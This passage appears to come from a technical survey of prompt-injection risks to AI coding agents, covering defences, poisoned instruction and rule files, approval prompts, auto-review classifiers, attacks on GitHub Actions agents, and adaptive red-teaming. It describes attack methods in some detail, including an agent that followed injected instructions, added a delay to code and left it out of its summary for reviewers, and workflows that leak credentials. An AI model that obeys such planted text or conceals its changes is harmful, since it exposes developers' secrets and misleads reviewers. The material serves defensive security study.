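| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
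| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither defence clearly reduced attack success for any model. The only change too large to put down to chance was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent, which the paper doesn't explain. These results probably understate how well outside enforcement works.

One reason is that the defenses were adapted from their original designs. Progent was designed for structured tool calls, but Mini-SWE-Agent produces free-form shell commands, which are much harder to sort into allowed and forbidden. The CaMeL-style version kept the idea of a fixed policy but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to these adaptations.

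The measure of attack success matters more, because INFUSE's judge counts any influence on what the agent does or decides. Human annotators, under matching instructions, count even unsuccessful compliance. If a hijacked assistant requests a private file and the policy blocks the request, the judge may still record a successful attack although nothing leaked. The comparison leaves out INFUSE's separate check for concrete traces, so a policy could block every theft and hardly change the figures in the table.

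The utility figures don't have this problem, and they show that these controls can make agents less useful. Progent cut the share of completed tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with utility results. The CaMeL-style control usually reduced it less, but still cut GPT-4o-mini's from 54.0% to 31.5%. A strict policy has to anticipate every action a task will need, which is much harder for an agent that installs software and fixes unfamiliar code than for an assistant that does the same three things with every report.

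Separating control from data has a similar drawback. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to follow the steps in a bug report and find the fault. The steps are in the untrusted text, so a planner that never reads the report cannot write them into its program. The developer must either let the report direct the agent or do that part of the work by hand.

Sandboxes also do little when the harm passes through a permitted channel. NemoClaw restricts network access and isolates files, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks no better on it than on plain OpenClaw. ClawSafety intercepted all outgoing actions on every harness and counted an attack as successful when, for example, the wrong value appeared in a draft. A network restriction could not prevent that, because the user had asked for the draft and would presumably send it. Some attacks in INFUSE instead tried to upload data to an outside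 address. Their success in a real deployment would depend on which connections the operator allows.

Enforcing permissions outside the model also relies on the harness being free of flaws, and researchers have found such flaws in agents that run in automated development pipelines. Even so, an operator can inspect and repair a restriction written in code.

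## Instruction files and approvals in interactive coding

Many developers run a coding agent on their own computer, where little protects their files from a hijacked model except a request for permission. Suppose a developer at the software company takes one of the reports labelled "crash" and asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent works in the project folder with the developer's privileges. It reads and edits files and proposes commands, such as installing a library or running the tests. The harness shows the developer each command and waits for an answer. The developer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the harness to stop asking, either for that kind of command or for everything.

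The folder usually also holds an instruction file with directions for agents on how to build and test the project and what conventions its code follows. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md, and the code editor Cursor has its own rule files. An attacker who can change such a file is better placed to mount an attack than one who can only file a bug report.

### How an instruction file reaches the model

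The agent adds AGENTS.md to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there until the end, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). It reads the project's README only on demand. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer harness, treats both files as untrusted because project contributors can change them.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how two coding harnesses deliver instruction files to the model. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message right after the system prompt, with an introduction telling the model to follow it exactly. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message. The project's code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Under an instruction hierarchy, the instruction file therefore has the same rank as the developer's own request,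 and the code ranks lowest.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with out-of-date instruction files. For example, a file might require one way of displaying progress messages when all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project in two separate runs. The agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, up from 4.2%.

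These instructions were harmless, and an agent that obeys an old rule about message formats might still refuse to upload passwords. Xu and Wu also didn't test the same text as a tool result, so rank is a plausible but unproven explanation. Still, these are recent models, and Claude Code's replies show that an agent can notice a problem with an instruction and comply anyway. The added sentence would do little against an attacker, because malicious instructions need not contradict any code.

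### Who can write to the file

On a public project, anyone can propose a change to the instruction file, and it takes effect once a maintainer accepts it. A developer who downloads a stranger's project gets the stranger's instruction file with it. Developers also copy instruction files from online collections. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers commonly copy skill files too, adapting the working steps but leaving the rules on behaviour largely unchanged. Code from an installed library can write to the instruction file as well. Many developers have the agent draft the first version by inspecting the project, so hostile text in a minor document might move into the instruction file, which ranks much higher, although none of these studies tested that.

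Bad lines can also stay in a configuration file for a long time. In a survey of 441 company repositories that Xu and Wu cite, developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first committing them.

An attacker can exploit a coding agent without asking it to run a command. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a rule file so that the agent imports the attacker's software package instead of the right one, and the developer sees one plausible line of code.

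### Your AI, My Shell

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding editors follow the instructions in a poisoned rule file. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a matching open-source project. To each test's rule file they added one of 314 requests to run a harmful command, based on a public library of tests for security software. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, both set to run commands without asking for approval. In each test, the user asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does). An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the automatic scoring 99.1% accurate.

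In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, attacks succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time, depending on the project. On one project the researchers also tested two named models in both editors:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot in VS Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The same model was 17 to 36 points less vulnerable in Copilot than in Cursor. Each figure is based on 314 attacks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini looks more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor and less vulnerable in Copilot, but the difference in Cursor is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor, which is 5 points from Claude's figure, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

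The researchers then varied the wording of both the developer's request and the planted text, using 20 of the attacks in Cursor's Auto mode. They rephrased the request, left out its reference to the rule file, or asked for a different task. According to the paper's text, 17 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded regardless of the request. Its results table lists 15 for the original request and 18 or 19 for the four variations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Either way, changing the request didn't protect the developer, presumably because the editor finds and reads the rule file whatever the task. None of the variations warned the agent about the file, so the test doesn't show whether a warning would help. Changing the planted text had a much larger effect, with between 0 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeding depending on the wording. An attack may therefore fail only because of how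 it was worded.

Turning off terminal access didn't remove the problem either. When the planted text asked for harmful code in the project's own files, the agent wrote it in 277 of 314 tests. That code would run the next time the developer started the program.

The models date from the first half of 2025, and the rates are too old to describe current products, though skill files were still the most dangerous channel on OpenClaw in *ClawSafety*'s 2026 tests. The closest recent test of coding agents covers a different channel, hostile text that the agent reads through browser tools. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in Claude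 Code, and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model and not adapted to the tested models. A low rate on browser content also doesn't establish a low rate for instruction files, which models are supposed to obey.

### A dependency that wrote an instruction file

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, shows how a malicious dependency (a library that a project relies on and that someone else usually maintains) can use an instruction file to manipulate a coding agent. NVIDIA's security testers built a small program that used a library they had made malicious, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with internet access off, not on a personal machine. When the project was built, the library's code ran and created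 an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the delay out of its summary for reviewers.

The agent was designed to trust a file because of its name and location, even though this one had appeared during the build and wasn't part of the project. NVIDIA sees this as a new path for a compromised dependency, which can now redirect the agent as well as run its own code. OpenAI received the report in July 2025 and concluded in August that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of the compromised dependency itself, so it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

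OpenAI's argument is strong in this demonstration. The program already called the malicious library, so the library could have caused the delay without Codex. But Codex wrote the delay into the developer's own code, where it would remain after the developer removed the library. A reviewer would also be reading it as part of a change a colleague had requested. NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact version of each dependency, restricting what can write to instruction files, and raising an alert when those files change unexpectedly.

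### Harmful setup steps in a clean project

In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) showed that an attack can work even if the project contains nothing malicious. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's notes described an ordinary first-time setup. When the agent skipped a step, the software stopped with an error message that gave the command to fix it, and the agent ran that command. The command started a script that fetched a setting from a server the attacker controlled and executed whatever the server returned. This gave the attacker control of a command line with the developer's privileges, including access to any stored passwords and keys.

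A scanner that checked the project's files would find no malicious code, because that code arrived only when the script ran. The agent had no contradictory or suspicious instruction to resist, since the developer wanted it to run the documented setup step. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same malicious code, so the attack is only partly new. The agent makes it easier because it carries out each step, including the recovery from the error, without pausing to open the script as a person might.

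Hall and Engelbrecht describe one demonstration and don't report how often it works or which permission mode was on. They recommend that agents show the developer what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. Showing the scripts seems feasible, but showing the download is harder because the attacker can change it between the check and the run.

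### What people approve

An approval prompt protects the developer only if the developer reads it and can tell what will happen. Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

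The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers on their own machines. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. But surveys of working developers have had similar results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The most common type was internet access and connected tools (36%), and the least common was reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%).

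Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the gap persisted after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

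Part of the problem is that approval prompts often show too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. The 0DIN setup command would look just as routine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products are a single line with the raw command, while previews of changes and written plans tell the user more. Users do reject requests when they have enough information to judge them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

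Writing rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared having users approve each action, having a model review actions, and having users write standing rules. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants blocked fewer unrequested actions with their own rules than with either alternative, and that they explicitly approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

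### Automatic approval

Many developers turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Automatic approval of this kind played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files. *Your AI, My Shell* also tested editors with automatic approval, so its success rates apply to editors in which nobody could refuse a command.

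In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews tool calls instead of the developer. This classifier blocks calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. Given the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, which a developer would need to know to judge how much it disrupts legitimate work.

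Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It therefore reviews prompts better than a tired person does, but it doesn't enforce fixed limits as a sandbox does.

In the Trajectory Labs results, the benefit depended heavily on the model. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, but the average success rate with all checks off was only 0.09%, so auto mode could reduce it very little. For GPT-5.6 Sol, attack success fell from 19.03% in the unguarded setting to 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. The unguarded setting also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of the drop.

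### What vendors set by default in 2026

In March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs in a sandbox with network access off, can typically touch only the project folder, and asks before going beyond these limits. By default, the user answers these requests. The user can hand them to a reviewer agent instead, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that this doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

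GitHub Copilot in VS Code has had three permission levels since at least April (GitHub, 2026). The default level shows confirmation dialogs when the settings require them. Bypass Approvals approves every tool call but still stops for questions. Under Autopilot, the agent works on its own until it finishes. In June, GitHub gave companies a setting that stops their developers from skipping the confirmation dialogs.

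| Product | Who decides by default | Limits that don't depend on approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, individual and Team plans, since August | A classifier | An optional sandbox |
| Codex | The user, for actions beyond the sandbox | Project folder only, network off |
| Copilot in VS Code | The user, where settings require it | Not part of the permission levels |

The last column matters most for attacks like 0DIN's, in which the command looks harmless. NVIDIA considers blocking network access to arbitrary sites mandatory for coding agents because it prevents an attacker from extracting data or opening a remote command line. With the network off, the setup script could not have fetched its instructions or connected back to the attacker. But the setup also had to download ordinary libraries, so the developer would probably have received a request for network access and, on the evidence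 above, approved it. An allowlist limited to the sites that host those libraries would let the installation finish without opening a route to the attacker's server.

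## Agents in automated development pipelines

Approval prompts need someone to answer them, but many coding agents now run unattended. Software teams use continuous integration (CI) pipelines to build and test a project each time someone proposes a change. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running these pipelines. Maintainers write a workflow file that lists the pipeline's steps and the event that starts it, and GitHub carries out the steps on a temporary machine called a runner.

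A workflow step can start a coding agent, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made step, called an action, for this purpose. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's action in September, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Most such agents review proposed changes or sort incoming reports. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 agent workflows and classified 38.4% as reviewing changes and 34.4% as sorting reports. Only 5.7% seemed to be for writing code.

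### From a new issue to a public comment

The bug-report assistant could run as a workflow of this kind. GitHub calls a bug report or similar entry an issue, and a proposed change a pull request. When someone files a report, four things happen:

1. The new issue triggers the workflow, so a stranger chooses when the agent runs.
2. The workflow copies the issue's title and body into the prompt, next to the instruction to choose a label.
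3. The agent starts on a runner that also holds credentials, usually a token for the project and a key for the model provider's service.
4. The workflow posts the agent's reply as a public comment. On a public project, anyone can also read the log of the run.

In an automated pipeline, unlike on a developer's own machine, nobody has to approve the agent's actions, and the attacker doesn't need a server to receive stolen data because GitHub publishes the agent's reply on a page the attacker can read. Blocking the runner's access to unknown addresses wouldn't stop data from leaking through that reply.

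When a stranger opens a pull request from their own copy of a project, GitHub's ordinary trigger withholds the project's secrets from the workflow. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, supplies them. An agent that reviews strangers' changes needs the model provider's API key, so maintainers have a reason to choose the riskier trigger. Isbarov and colleagues switched Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` to test it on outside contributions. They also found that agents loaded instruction files from the proposed change before any maintainer had accepted it.

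Attackers already look for these workflows. In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw submitted malicious contributions to several open-source projects, including two from the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog reports that its existing controls held and that it then strengthened them. In the Clinejection case, cited in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an attack that began with a planted issue reached another project's release pipeline and made it possible to publish an unauthorised package.

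### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack pattern he named Comment and Control, which worked against agents from three vendors. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

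| Agent | What starts it | Where the credentials came out | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review | A new pull request | A review comment or the run's log | Blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue or a comment on it | A public comment | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A person assigning an issue to Copilot | A change pushed to the project | Classed it as a known limitation of the architecture |

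All three vendors gave an agent a command line on a machine that held credentials and had it read text written by strangers. Anthropic's agent reviews code for security faults, which requires reading the change and writing up findings but not running arbitrary commands. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and then removed the agent's access to one command. Guan thinks Anthropic should have allowed only the tools that a review needs. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still works in principle, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

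Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools. GitHub already had three protective layers around Copilot, including a network firewall, and none of them prevented the leak. The credentials leaked through an ordinary change to the project, which a coding agent has to be able to make. According to Techzine, GitHub's March roadmap includes plans for an outgoing-traffic firewall and scoped secrets, which limit where a credential is available. The scoped secrets look more useful here, since the leak did not require sending the credentials outside GitHub.

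These were demonstrations, and they don't show how often the attacks would succeed.

### Novee Security's findings

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, looked for weaknesses in the harnesses themselves. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own projects, using default or vendor-recommended configurations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported the results in July 2026.

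In the default workflow for Claude Code's own project, the harness allowed a command because the command only read data, and a later stage published the agent's output by default. A reviewer could reasonably have approved either decision, but together they put secrets on a public page. Several times, Anthropic patched the flaw and Meged found another way to get the same result.

OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory in a public vulnerability database, gives the Gemini CLI flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and describes two faults. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically loaded settings from the project folder, even if the folder's contents came from a stranger's pull request. In the mode that approves every action, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so an operator who had allowed one harmless command had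 in effect allowed all of them. Google recommended a strict list for workflows that sort strangers' issues, but the list had no effect in this mode.

Version 0.39.1 fixes both problems. The operator must now mark a folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads that folder's settings, and the list applies even when it approves actions automatically.

OpenAI's problem was in a workflow for finding duplicate issues, where agents ran one after another in a shared folder. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that an attacker could get the first agent to leave a file that manipulated the second. Codex's sandbox protects a list of locations, which evidently did not include the one where this file was left. All three vendors have released fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects.

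### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets maintainers describe a workflow in ordinary language, which GitHub's software converts into a workflow file. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026), a post from the firm Noma Security, describes an attack on one such workflow. The workflow was configured to run when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and reply in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other projects, including private ones. Levi planted a request in an issue on a public project, and the agent fetched a file from a private project and posted its contents under the issue.

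Giving the workflow read access across the organisation was the same mistake as issuing the bug-report assistant a token for the company's whole account. Agentic workflows don't have this access by default. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a maintainer has to supply a personal access token that covers the other projects. Levi calls GitLost a vulnerability in GitHub's product, but it also depended on a maintainer having added that access.

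A workflow that starts when an issue is assigned appears to include a human check, because maintainers normally read issues before assigning them. In Levi's demonstration, another automation assigned the issue before anyone had read it.

An operator can close this route by confining the workflow to its own project. Operators also have less reason than before to store a powerful token. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), these workflows have been able to run without one since June, and GitHub recommends the built-in workflow token for connecting to the model behind Copilot. A workflow that needs to read private projects should not take instructions from strangers or reply in public.

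### Safe steps that combine into a leak

Each step in these workflows can pass a security review while the whole workflow fails. Let A(x) be the set of people allowed to see an item x, such as a file or a password, and let V(c) be the set of people who can see an output channel c, such as a public comment. If strangers can influence the agent, the workflow is certain not to leak only if:

V(c) ⊆ A(x) for every item x that the agent can read and every channel c that it can write to.

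Everyone who can see the output must already be allowed to see the item. This condition applies to each pair of item and output, so checking it requires reviewing what the agent reads and what it writes together.

Suppose the bug-report assistant can read bug reports, public code and private code, and can write comments, labels and a public log. That makes nine pairs of an input and an output. The six that involve bug reports or public code are harmless. Private code can leak through comments or the log, while pairing it with labels is nearly harmless if they must come from a fixed list. If comments were turned off, private code could still leak through the log, whereas removing access to private code would make every remaining pair safe.

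Multiple stages complicate this because if one stage writes a file that a second stage reads, the first can indirectly use the second's output channels, as the flaw in OpenAI's workflow showed. Meged recommends tracing every path by which the agent's output, or anything else the agent can change, reaches a later stage with different privileges. The operator should then check whether that stage publishes the material, loads it as configuration or passes it to a more powerful tool.

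A test of the model alone cannot find these leaks, because they depend on what else is on the runner. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test whole workflows. It creates a temporary project on GitHub, starts a real workflow, plants the hostile text and checks what changed in the project. They compared its results on 69 possible attack routes with those of three simulated environments, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. On GitHub itself, 14 of the routes worked and 55 failed.

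| Simulated environment | Working routes it detected | Failed routes it flagged as working | Agreement with live results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

On some routes, the model in the simulation followed the planted instruction, but the simulated machine held no credential to steal, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. A real runner did hold one, because the standard step that downloads the project had stored the project's token with the files. The simulators also lacked GitHub's sandbox and network rules, so AgentDojo predicted some leaks that could not happen on a real runner.

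The agreement column is misleading because InjecAgent and ToolEmu each scored 79.7% by declaring every route safe, which was correct in 55 of 69 cases.

Isbarov and colleagues included routes that depend on the state of a live runner, so the comparison was unfavourable to the simulators by design. With only 14 working routes, the 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate runs from 45% to 88%. Isbarov and colleagues don't fault the benchmarks, whose designers never meant them to model pipelines. Still, an operator who tested the assistant only in a simulator could miss a leak in the actual workflow.

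### Why patches moved the weakness

Meged told Help Net Security that he learned from each of Anthropic's patches where to look next. A patch that blocks one route removes one pair in the notation above, but the agent still reads strangers' text on a machine with the same credentials, and some other output usually remains public. By the last round, Meged was recovering secrets through a channel that none of the earlier patches had addressed.

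Meged blames the bounty system rather than carelessness for the patches. He says that paying separately for each bug encourages vendors to treat each one as closed. He would prefer harnesses to check a command or website again when a later stage uses it, instead of relying on an earlier judgement that it was safe. His company makes its money from finding such flaws, but Anthropic's response to Comment and Control, which blocked a single command, fits his description.

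Broader fixes can disrupt existing workflows. Google's update stopped some workflows from loading their settings, and Google warned that others might fail silently once the list of permitted commands took effect. Operators can restore the old behaviour by setting one variable that declares the folder trusted. Google tells operators who handle strangers' text to secure the workflow first, but the variable works even if they skip this step, so an operator could install the patch and still load untrusted settings.

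Agents can also change without the operator updating them. Google's action runs the newest version of Gemini CLI by default, so operators got the fix automatically, and they get every other change the same way. A test from March may therefore have covered a version that the workflow no longer runs. Pinning the version prevents this but delays security patches until someone updates it. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 24% of the ready-made actions in workflows triggered by issues or comments were pinned to an exact version. Even a pinned action can download a newer agent when it runs.

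Workflows also change often. The histories in GHAgentCI contain 125,266 versions with an agent across 15,928 workflow files, or about eight per file. Rerunning every test after every edit would be expensive, but the tests needed depend on the edit. One useful test is a script like those in *ceLLMate*, which attempts the attacker's actions directly and produces the same result each time.

| What changed | What may be different | What to run again |
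| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt or the model | How often the agent follows planted text | Live attacks and ordinary reports |
| A tool, credential or output channel | What a hijacked agent can reach and publish | The script, then live attacks |
| The version of the harness or action | Which restrictions the software enforces | The script, live attacks and ordinary reports |

The ordinary reports in the last row matter because of silent failures like those Google warned about. Live attacks may need fewer repetitions than tests in a simulator. Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs had the same outcome, presumably because the runner's setup decided most outcomes.

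### Preventive settings

The operator can first limit who can start the agent. According to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the Claude and Codex actions run by default only for users who can already change the project. Both have settings that relax this restriction. Tenki, a vendor of code-review software, reports that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it, and that other projects copied the example even though Anthropic's documentation flagged the setting as risky. The checks can also have faults. GMO Flatt Security reported vulnerabilities in the Claude action, which Anthropic fixed as of version 1.0.94. Wang and colleagues found a check on who can start the agent in only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions they examined, so workflow authors usually have to write their own.

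None of this helps the bug-report assistant much, because its job is to answer strangers. A maintainer could approve each run, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that users get no answer without approval, and an approved run is still exposed to malicious input. Since the assistant's trigger has to stay open to strangers, its other settings have to be strict.

The agent's token should give access only to the issues in one public project. A workflow can hold several tokens for different jobs, and GitHub offers a separate one for the server that supplies the agent's tools. The key for the model provider is harder to remove because the agent can't run without the model. The operator should at least keep that key out of any environment where the agent can execute commands.

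Dividing the work into stages limits what a hijacked agent can do. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow from OpenAI's Codex project that does nearly the same job as the assistant. In the first stage, an agent reads the issue's title and body and returns a list of labels. In the second, an ordinary script applies them. In their simplified version, any user could start the workflow, and the second stage applied whatever labels the agent returned. They count both the issue text reaching the agent and the unchecked labels as vulnerabilities. But if the first stage holds no valuable credentials and can't write to the project, and the second accepts only labels from a fixed list, an attacker can probably do little more than cause a wrong label to be applied.

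The last setting is a review of the output. GitHub's agentic workflows let maintainers list the kinds of output an agent may produce and, as GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains, the projects it may write to. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* offers a template that restricts reading to the current project, turns off network access and permits one comment per run. The limit on reading would have stopped GitLost, but the limit on comments would not have, because one comment was enough to publish the private file. For the assistant, the maintainers could write a few standard replies for the agent to choose from and hold anything else until a person has read it.

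### How common the risky settings are

In the largest survey, GHAgentCI, Ogenrwot and colleagues searched nearly 197,000 active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found agent workflows in use in 4,598 of them. Among workflows started by issues or comments, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% declare what their token may do. A workflow that declares nothing gets the project's default permissions, which may be narrow, so the other 81% are not all dangerous. Of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target`, the trigger that supplies secrets, 55% restrict who can start them, leaving about 147 without a restriction. Ogenrwot and colleagues identified these restrictions automatically and caution against treating them as a definitive security assessment. They also left out projects with fewer than 300 commits, whose maintainers may be less careful.

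Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows that use AI-related actions for complete attack routes. Their software flagged 519, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. Of these, 343 were previously unreported. They notified the maintainers of 187 and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24. A workflow counts as exploitable if a stranger's text can reach the agent, or a script that uses its answer, without passing an effective check, whether or not a current model would obey the text.

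That search also started from references to ready-made actions, which fewer new workflows use. According to Ogenrwot and colleagues, the share of new agent workflows built on a vendor's action fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share that start the agent with a typed command rose from 7.3% to 27.6%, and such a search would miss many of those.

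## How hard the assessor attacks

An operator who reruns live attacks after each change to a workflow has to decide which attacks to run. A fixed list, such as the attacks that come with AgentDojo, is the easiest choice. A low attack success rate on the list shows that the system resists those attacks, but an attacker whose malicious report fails against the bug-report assistant can reword it and file another that isn't on the list.

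Developers also train and tune defences on known attacks, so a defence may do well on a list of such attacks partly because it has learned what they look like. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba: one with no special training, one with the training used for Meta-SecAlign, and one with their own. They ran AgentDojo's standard attack on each version, then had another model write and revise attacks for 80 of the test cases, with up to 800 attempts per case.

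| Training against injection | Standard attack | Up to 800 revised attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's training removed more than nine tenths of the successes against the standard attack, but almost none against an attacker who kept revising. Meta-SecAlign learns from simple simulated attacks that all follow a fixed template. For SecPO, the researchers searched for strong attacks on a smaller model while it trained, with up to 240 attempts per example, and then trained Qwen on the results. They also changed the training objective, which had been holding the model close to its undefended behaviour. The 8.8% is seven cases out of 80, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%.

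### Four kinds of test

| Test | Where the attacks come from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list | Researchers write them in advance and use them on every system | Developers can train against the list, and it ages |
| Automated search | A program proposes attacks, sees the results and revises them | The result depends on the program's skill and budget |
| Adaptive attack on a known defence | An assessor studies the defence and designs attacks to get past it | It takes expert work for each defence |
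| Human competition | Many people attack the same systems, usually for prizes | It is expensive to repeat, and people spread their effort unevenly |

The categories overlap, since an assessor can give a search program a description of the defence. Fixed lists also have the advantage of testing two configurations with identical attacks, so a difference in the results comes from the configurations or from chance. With a search, the difference may also arise because the search happened to find stronger attacks against one of them. A fixed list is therefore good for detecting that an edit has made a system more vulnerable, but poor for deciding that the system is safe.

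### CAISI's tests of January 2025

CAISI showed the weakness of fixed lists of attacks early. It tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024 and then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's workplace tasks, then measured them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so an attacker would not have needed to know much about the system.

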